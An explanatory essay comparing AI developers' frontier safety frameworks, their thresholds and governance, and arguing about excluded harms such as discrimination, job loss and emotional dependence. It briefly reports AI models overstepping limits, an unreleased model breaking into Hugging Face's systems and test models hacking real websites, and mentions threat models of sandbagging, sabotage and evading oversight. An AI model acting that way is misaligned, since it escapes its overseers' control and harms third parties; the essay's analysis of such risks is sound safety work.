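# Harms left out of AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, and the case for including them

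## What a frontier safety framework is and what it commits a company to

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe dangers it tests its most capable models for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. The name varies by company. Anthropic publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists twelve companies that had one as of December 2025.

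OpenAI calls each type of danger it handles this way a "tracked category", and the term also fits the other companies' documents. According to METR, the most common categories are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Most frameworks leave out several other harms that people link to AI. One is discrimination, as when a model that sorts job applications marks down people whose names suggest a particular ethnic background. Another is job loss, as when an insurer hands its claims work to AI agents and dismisses the staff who did it. A third is environmental damage from data centres, for instance when a power company keeps a gas plant open to supply one. A fourth is emotional dependence, an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's wellbeing or human relationships. For example, a teenager might talk to a chatbot for hours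 every night and stop seeing friends. These are excluded harms, meaning harms that a framework does not track, even if the company deals with them elsewhere.

### Origins

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September that year (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed on 18 December with a "beta" framework, in which it committed to rating each model from low to critical in several risk categories, both before and after adding safeguards (OpenAI, 2023). It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing one only if that rating was high or lower.

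Google DeepMind dates the first version of its frontier safety framework to 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety, to publish such frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twenty companies had made this commitment and METR listed twelve published frameworks.

### How a framework works

A company first names a danger and builds a threat model, which describes who would do the damage, by what steps, and where a capable AI system would remove an obstacle. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the risk becomes serious, and tests its models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it or, at the most dangerous levels, before developing it any further.

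The trigger is what a model can do in tests, so a company can act before anyone has been hurt. Harms that have never happened leave no record of accidents to learn from, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this as a reason for building safeguards against them.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update the document.

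### One category step by step: biological and chemical capability at OpenAI

The second version of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, is among the more detailed, and its biological and chemical category shows the whole sequence. The framework covers only severe harm, which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangers fit that definition closely enough to track. For each tracked category, it sets two thresholds, High and Critical.

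| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Give a novice (someone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory tools, carry out the full making of a biological threat without human intervention |
| What OpenAI fears | More frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, using known agents | A new agent as severe as the most dangerous known ones, with millions of deaths |
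| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model against theft, and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The High threshold depends on uplift, which is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. OpenAI measures uplift against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a novice could have found then with a search engine and a textbook does not count as High.

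The tests follow the path an attacker would have to take, which OpenAI divides into five stages: ideation (forming a plan), acquisition (getting the materials), magnification (producing enough of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release (spreading it). Specialists write questions for each stage, including some on how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Other tests examine whether the model can use tools, for example to order precursor materials online. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may get round refusals. It treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

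Most of this testing is automated, with scores set in advance that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold. If the scores leave doubt, the company can order what it calls a deep dive, which may include testing by human experts, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. The scores alone don't decide this, because the group also considers how sound the tests were.

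If the answer is yes, a Safeguards Report comes next. It lists the ways this release could cause severe harm, matches each to a safeguard, gives evidence that the safeguard works and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI can argue that the release is protected against malicious users because the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to trick it, because monitoring would catch an abuser in time, or because only trustworthy people will have access. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

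OpenAI first did this for biology in the summer of 2025. In June, as its models neared the High level, the company set out how it would strengthen safeguards and testing, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* treated the launch as High. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence of the meaningful help that the threshold describes, but it activated the safeguards as a precaution. A year later it treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including the cheapest, the same way, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The two GPT-6.2 models of November 2026 are also High in this category, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement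 Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical biological levels.

Outside testers sometimes find faults in time for the company to fix them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's three weeks of testing before the model's launch on 17 November. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of protections had refused throughout, so the fault was in only one of several layers of protection. The framework leaves such testing largely to OpenAI's discretion, because the company promises it only when a tester is available and OpenAI judges that the release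 warrants testing.

### What happens at the Critical level

No OpenAI model has a Critical rating in biology, but the Critical threshold in cybersecurity has led the company to restrict its own work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

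The pressure also grew because an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both developments as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, for two weeks on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. New monitoring required roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

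OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents it as the company's first model at the Critical cyber level and describes stronger protections against harmful use. The rating therefore led to delay, expense and new safeguards, but it did not prevent the release. Thresholds in these frameworks set conditions on release, and a company may release a model if it believes it has met them.

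The method also depends on the company's estimate of what its models can do. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### What a danger gains by inclusion

For each tracked category, OpenAI must run automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release and on agents that substantially advance what its systems can do, even if only staff will use them. It must also run the tests on existing models when a change, such as publishing a model's weights, makes the earlier reports out of date. If the result is High, OpenAI can release the model only with safeguards. The evidence goes to senior people, who must reach a decision about it.

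For major releases, OpenAI also commits to publishing what it tested, how the model did in each tracked category, and why it decided to release the model. If the model is above High, the company also commits to describing its safeguards. It may shorten or redact parts to protect safety or intellectual property, but outsiders can still check its later conduct against what it published.

OpenAI also keeps a second list, called research categories, for dangers that might one day qualify for the first. It promises to study these dangers and, where feasible, share what it learns, but it sets no High or Critical thresholds for them. The framework makes no commitments about harms on neither list, although the company may still work on them under other rules.

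### Who writes the rules and who can change them

Each company writes its own framework. At OpenAI, the leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. As with decisions on models, the group recommends changes to the framework and the leadership decides, subject to the board. OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

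Companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that hurried tests are worse tests. But critics might worry about a company policing itself, since Anthropic had set the deadline, missed it, judged the lapse harmless and then extended the deadline. Since April 2026 its policy has given some power to a separate governance body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers.

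OpenAI's arrangements were also changing in 2026. The 2023 framework had given the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team. In August 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided responsibility for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks among other units (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*). In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that Astra might be at that level, it was still promising a revision.

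California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as METR notes, though they still set their own thresholds.

### Other safety documents

A framework is one of several documents in which a company deals with safety, and they are easily confused. A usage policy sets rules for customers; OpenAI's, for example, prohibits using its products for political campaigning. Rules of model behaviour, which OpenAI publishes as its Model Spec, describe how the model should respond to people. A system card accompanies a release and reports the results of many tests, only some of which the framework requires. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with Californian and European law, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

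System cards show which harms a company assesses under its framework and which it handles elsewhere. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 covers bias among the baseline safety tests, the routine checks of a model's output before release. The later section on the Preparedness Framework starts with biological and chemical capability. Likewise, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts simulated conversations about mental health under "Health", four chapters before "Preparedness".

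OpenAI described its 2023 framework as "just one piece" of a safety effort that also included work on bias, and Google DeepMind points to other Google practices for risks outside its own framework. A company can thus test for a harm that its framework excludes, publish the score and train the model to do better. But the framework sets no threshold for that harm. OpenAI's framework, for example, does not require the company to hold back a model's release, however badly the model does on a bias test.

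## What current frameworks track and what they omit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track whether their models could help with biological and chemical weapons or automate AI research. They differ on whether to track cyberattacks, manipulation and nuclear weapons. None has a threshold for discrimination, job loss, environmental damage or emotional dependence.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025.

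| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category, no threshold | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold; left to threat intelligence research | Tracked | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
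| AI systems acting against human control | Tracked | Research categories; some safeguards depend on the cyber threshold | Tracked |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Removed in 2025 and left to other policies | Tracked, but marked exploratory |
| Discrimination | Not named; general reference to other work | No category; bias tests outside the framework | Not named; general reference to other practices |
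| Job loss | Left to economic research | No category | Not named; general reference to other practices |
| Environmental damage | Not named; general reference to other work | No category | Not named; general reference to other practices |
| Emotional dependence | Not named; related harms left to safeguards research | No category; mental health tests outside the framework | Not named; general reference to other practices |

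The three companies make different commitments even about the dangers they all track. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations if competitors don't. It must still analyse each tracked danger in a public risk report every three to six months, discuss whether its models have crossed the threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk, but none of these requirements apply to the harms it excludes.

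OpenAI has no tracked category for models that act against human control. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that a high rating triggers safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) only in the cyber category. These safeguards therefore depend on how good the model is at hacking.

### What the tracked dangers have in common

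Most tracked dangers involve either a person who intends harm or an AI system that works against its operators. Google defines misuse as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, and includes weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation in this category. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds also concern attackers. One applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The other applies when a well-funded team can use a model in place of a specialist with skills that only a few hundred people have, to design a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A third threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them.

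The four social harms usually involve neither an attacker nor a model that fails to follow instructions. An employer who uses a model to sort job applications may have no wish to discriminate, and the model may be doing what the employer asked. The same goes for an insurer that replaces its claims staff, or a teenager who talks to a chatbot all night. A company that looks only for attackers and disobedient models won't find these harms, however large they become.

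Automated AI research is different because the danger comes from a model doing what its developer wants. Anthropic fears that it could threaten international security and suddenly change the global balance of power. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

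Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the combined gain in a year is 9 × 9 = 81 times. Google has a similar threshold for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at roughly the same cost.

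Both companies therefore try to judge whether AI can replace their own researchers, but not other skilled workers, and only as a warning of faster AI development. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, an internal Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic has no comparable threshold for claims handlers or call-centre workers.

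A commenter on *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post about the same assessment, argued that a model able to replace Anthropic's staff could also replace people in many other jobs. That is plausible for office work, though less so for jobs that need physical presence. Anthropic's own discussion of automated research covers power shifts within and between countries and loss of human control, but not disruption to the labour market.

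### How the companies describe their scope

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says it uses the term in its plain meaning, and it gives no number of deaths or dollars. It writes that these "are not the only risks we consider important", and refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns.

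OpenAI's definition of severe harm has numbers for both. A large enough wave of unemployment might fit either company's definition, so the definitions alone don't explain why job loss is missing.

OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the 2025 version. The framework's research categories, which also leave out social harms, are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capability.

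Google writes that its other responsibility practices "address other risks in addition to the severe risks in scope". It considers a wide range of risks when choosing what to track and promises to keep looking for new areas where severe harm might arise. But it doesn't list the risks it considered and rejected, or give its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it ever considered tracking job loss or emotional dependence.

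The omissions affect how Google decides whether a model is safe enough. If a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. A model that marked down job applicants from one ethnic group would therefore pass if it had no dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research. Google notes that its other risk management may require stricter measures, so it might still stop the release or fix the fault, but the framework itself wouldn't require it to do either.

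In April 2026 Google also added a lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, for risks that are significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models that can evade basic oversight. Google says it may add more. Severity therefore no longer fully explains what Google leaves out, because it now tracks some lesser harms in areas it already covered.

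### Other developers and the exceptions

The other nine companies on METR's list of twelve are Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. Most of the larger ones follow the same pattern. In their 2025 versions, Meta's framework covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and xAI's covered those and loss of control. Microsoft's covered weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, while Amazon's covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

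NVIDIA is the clearest exception. Its 2025 framework lists discrimination at scale alongside weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, also departs from the pattern. It starts from the harms its customers might encounter in their industries, including discriminatory outputs. Listing a harm commits a company to less than setting a threshold with required safeguards would, but these two frameworks show that a developer can include discrimination and still address the more familiar dangers.

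*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, grades all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. One criterion is whether the company justifies excluding the risks it leaves out. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company had a systematic way of looking for risks it didn't already know about.

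These scores measure what companies have published. A company might do careful work that it never describes, or do a poor job of the work it does describe. The weights also reflect SaferAI's judgement about what matters, and Anthropic and Google have both issued new versions of their frameworks since the study. Even so, the low scores make it hard to assume that a company left out a harm because it studied the harm thoroughly and found it minor.

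### Wider catalogues of risk

Catalogues by outside researchers are broader. The AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain, sorts risks from published taxonomies into seven domains. One covers discrimination and toxic content, another how people interact with AI, including overreliance, and a third socioeconomic and environmental harms. The repository therefore includes all four of the social harms. But it collects risks that others have described and doesn't rank them by severity, so its breadth is only weak evidence that a developer should track any one of them.

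The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a better comparison, because it concentrates on the most capable general-purpose systems. More than a hundred experts contributed to it, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Besides biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, it discusses effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including the use of AI companions. But it was written to inform governments about risks, not to decide when a company should hold back a model, so a risk it covers can still be a poor fit for a capability threshold.

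### How Anthropic chooses which threats to track

Anthropic explains its choices more fully than Google does. Its policy requires every risk report to set out the criteria for selecting threats, and the February *Risk Report* (2026) does so in an appendix. Anthropic gives extra attention to a few risks because it believes this will produce more robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that some of these safeguards will also work against other risks.

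The first criterion is a combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, which is the probability of each potential harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the potential harms:

expected damage = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + …

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has the same expected damage as a certain loss of a billion dollars. Calculating expected damage therefore gives rare catastrophes no priority over common, smaller harms. Anthropic's policy gives them priority before any such calculation, by limiting its scope to catastrophic risk.

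The second criterion is that AI clearly adds risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions create. For the third, Anthropic compares each scenario with history. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to think AI will change the pattern. It also considers other factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to get, which would make prevention more important.

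The social harms meet these criteria unevenly. Discrimination in hiring long predates AI, so a critic of including it could say that AI's role is not distinct, although one model used by thousands of employers could repeat the same bias on a scale no single recruiter could. Job loss and electricity use show up in regular statistics, which makes a late response more feasible than it would be after a pandemic. Emotional attachment to a chatbot clearly involves AI, and its signs may appear only in private conversations.

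Anthropic publishes assessments against the criteria only for the threats it has already chosen to include. Readers can check why biological weapons qualified, but not which criterion job loss failed.

The appendix does give examples of risks that other teams handle:

- Safeguards research covers child safety, political bias, suicide and self-harm, and the encouragement of users' delusions.
- The Economic Index, a research project on how people use AI at work, gathers data on potential effects on jobs.
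- Threat intelligence research covers the use of AI models in cyberattacks.
- Alignment research covers problems such as sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

The list doesn't include environmental damage. It includes political bias, but that is a different problem from discrimination against a job applicant. Since the list gives only examples, leaving out a harm doesn't prove that nobody at Anthropic works on it.

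### Why Anthropic has no cyber threshold

The omissions extend beyond social harms. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. None covers people using Claude, Anthropic's model, to carry out cyberattacks.

The February appendix assigns cyberattacks to threat intelligence research but doesn't specify which criterion they fail. The most likely are the first and the third. Cyberattacks are common, but none has yet killed people on the scale of a pandemic. Thezvi interprets the argument as being that cyber risks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds the exclusion odd because developers have to deal with them in practice.

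OpenAI and Google, by contrast, both track cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because of its cyber threshold. Google includes cyberattacks on the grounds that a model could add expected harm at a severe scale. It recommends only moderate security for such models, however, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage.

Anthropic treats cyberattacks as a serious danger in other documents. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with Californian law, covers cyber offence as well as nuclear and radiological threats. In June, Anthropic (2026) urged governments to invest in making "a biological or cyber attack" harder to carry out. Its September *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of abuse between December 2025 and August 2026, and tries to measure how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each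 operation.

Some incidents have also occurred without a malicious user. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one set of tests, and they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic's threat model for misalignment covers some hacking by AI systems, such as a model planting vulnerabilities in its developer's code, so the gap mainly concerns human attackers.

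The Frontier Compliance Framework has its own tiers for evaluating what models can do. Anthropic lists the dangers it covers as weapons, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, so it also leaves out social harms.

Anthropic has also narrowed some of the categories it tracks. In May 2026 it rewrote its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to focus on models that replace scarce human expertise, and thezvi worries that this ignores other routes to such weapons. The February threat model for sabotage included innocent mistakes by AI systems in high-stakes situations, but thezvi says the August version leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. thezvi objects that much of the harm in the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face was incidental to what the model was trying to do.

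### The effect on judgements of cost and benefit

Anthropic uses its risk reports to judge whether its work is good for the world overall. In February, it concluded that its development and release of models passed "a societal cost-benefit test". To assess harms, it relied on its finding that risks were low for each of its priority threats. The benefits it counted were much more varied, including discounts of 70% to 75% for non-profits, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, and published research on how AI could affect jobs and elections.

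This comparison counts a wider range of benefits than harms. It includes discounts for charities and Anthropic's research on employment, but leaves out any unemployment that its models cause, including jobs that those charities cut because of Claude. The conclusion might still hold if social harms were included, since the benefits could be far larger. But a company that tests only for catastrophes has shown, at most, that its catastrophic risks are worth taking. It would need to estimate ordinary harms too before claiming that its models are good for society as a whole.

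## Arguments that a narrow scope is principled

OpenAI's framework tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five written criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. These criteria don't single out any harm for exclusion. If OpenAI applies them evenly, whether a danger is tracked depends on its features rather than on the company's convenience.

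### The five criteria applied to biological weapons and job loss

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons | Job loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm | Passes: a model could coach a novice through making a known agent | Passes: employers could replace staff with AI agents |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Passes: specialists can write questions for each stage of making a weapon | Arguable: tests can show whether a model does the work, but not whether employers will dismiss people |
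| Severe | A plausible route to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Passes on deaths alone | Arguable: could pass on economic damage |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale, with those actors or at that cost, using tools from about 2021 | Passes if novices could not have made the weapon with those tools | Arguable: automation is old, but no software in 2021 could do most office work |
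| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harms that people feel as soon as the outcome occurs, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Passes: nobody can bring back the dead, and a new agent could spread before a vaccine exists | Fails: losses build up over months or years, and benefits, retraining and new jobs can repair some of the damage |

Job loss might count as severe because OpenAI includes economic damage in its definition of severe harm. If two million people each lost a $60,000 salary and took two years to find equivalent work, they would lose $240 billion in pay. But the framework doesn't define economic damage. If OpenAI counts only losses to the economy as a whole, employers' savings would offset much of that sum, and the net effect might even be a gain.

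The difficulty of measuring other harms is a weaker reason for a narrow scope than it seems. No test of a model can predict whether an insurer will dismiss its claims staff, or whether a terrorist will use the model's biological knowledge in an attack. OpenAI asks only that tests track the potential for harm. A model's success rate on real insurance claims would be a reasonable measure of the potential for job losses, though cost, regulation and customers' preferences would also affect how many employers replaced staff.

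The fifth criterion is the one that job loss clearly fails. A dismissed worker feels the harm at once, but the criterion makes more sense as a test of whether anyone would have time to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that risks that belong in a framework typically lack adequate warning signs, so developers may not have time to react. With job loss, monthly unemployment figures provide that warning.

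The criteria have also excluded nuclear weapons, which are not a social harm, from OpenAI's tracked categories. OpenAI moved them to its research categories, partly because it can't fully study their development without classified information. This is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design the criteria just to exclude awkward topics such as employment.

### Objections to "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable"

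OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its criteria were informed by Meta's framework, which Meta (2025) issued on 3 February, ten weeks before OpenAI's. The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four criteria, and its definitions of "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable" match OpenAI's almost word for word. OpenAI defines these two criteria without arguing for them, so the case for them has to come from elsewhere.

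Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fail its criteria because they "unfold gradually" or people can partly remedy them, and says it handles these through other processes. The last criterion can therefore exclude a harm as large as the ones Meta tracks. Sorting harms by how much time people have to respond is sensible, but a company that relies on this criterion can't also claim to track every catastrophe.

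Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI who publishes as thezvi, accepts in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that it is reasonable to leave out a harm if society can deal with it after it starts. He sees a problem, however, with harms that remove people's ability or desire to fix them. In his example, a highly persuasive model gradually changes what people believe, and nobody would use the remedy that exists in theory because they would oppose any attempt to undo the change.

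This objection applies better to some social harms than to others. It applies fairly well to emotional dependence, because someone deeply attached to a chatbot may resist giving it up. It applies partly to carbon dioxide from gas plants, since emissions add up slowly and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. It applies less well to job loss, because people who lose their jobs know what has happened and can vote for a government that promises to help. Job loss could still become hard to reverse if firms stopped training beginners and then lost the experienced staff who could teach them, but that would take years, and governments would have many chances to step in.

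Both companies also interpret the criteria generously for some dangers they do track. OpenAI justifies tracking AI self-improvement as a "potentially irremediable" risk, but describes the acceleration it fears as hard to track and its consequences as hard to predict. One sign of the Critical level is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months, which is fast but not instantaneous.

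Meta doesn't try to list the catastrophes that might follow a loss of control, because it considers many of them unforeseeable. It assumes instead that catastrophic harm would eventually occur. Its cybersecurity category also includes mass scams, such as "pig butchering", in which a fraudster spends weeks winning a victim's trust before taking their money. Losses from scams accumulate one victim at a time, and banks can refund some of them. In both respects, scams are more like job loss than like a pandemic. Meta includes them because AI could make them far cheaper to run on a large scale. AI could also make it far cheaper to replace office workers on a large scale.

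"Net new" has a different weakness, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If a company compares each new model only with what is already available, small increases can add up without any one model crossing a threshold. For example, if ten successive models each increase the number of people able to carry out an attack by 10%, the total grows to about 2.6 times the original number (1.1¹⁰). OpenAI largely avoids this problem when it compares its models with the tools of 2021.

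That fixed baseline also weakens the objection that discrimination long predates AI. Under OpenAI's wording, a harm that existed before 2021, as terrorism and hacking did, can still be net new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost. To exclude discrimination on this ground, OpenAI would need to show that AI adds little to its scale, which the framework doesn't attempt. Discrimination is probably less likely to meet the severity criterion, since its victims rarely suffer grave injury and their financial losses are hard to add up.

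### Protected attention for the gravest risks

OpenAI writes that it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". A committee that handled both pandemic risks and complaints about bias or upset users might spend most of its meetings on the complaints, because those can arrive every week and no AI model has yet caused a pandemic. Anthropic similarly worries about "spreading ourselves thin". The Frontier Model Forum adds that the nuclear, financial and national security sectors all separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

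Public pressure is unlikely to make AI developers focus on catastrophic risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, did worst in every demographic group. A company that followed its customers' worries might neglect the dangers that could kill the most people.

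OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra is at the Critical cyber level, and the slowdown over the model shows that a tracked category can command attention. This is evidence for having thresholds, but it is little evidence of how many there should be. The cyber threshold would have required the same safeguards if the framework had also contained a category for employment.

A short list of risks doesn't guarantee enough staff to work on them either. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI denies disbanding its Preparedness team. If the reports of the break-up are right, the company dissolved the group responsible for its gravest risks while its list of those risks was still short.

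The main objection to the attention argument is that the gravest risks already get too much attention, at the expense of people AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 essay that discusses existential risk from AI, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated, among other things,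 how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause one rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms didn't consistently fall. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the closest result to a distraction effect. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against a cut-off of 0.05). In the third experiment, which had more participants, the change was small, statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction.

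The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make the public forget about bias or unemployment. They don't measure how companies assign their staff, or what regulators and funders work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, makes the same distinction. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

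The claim about institutions needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps, including that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that it leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards the future. For each step, it examines whether the effect is real, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms. It finds reasons for doubt throughout, but accepts that executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation while promoting self-regulation.

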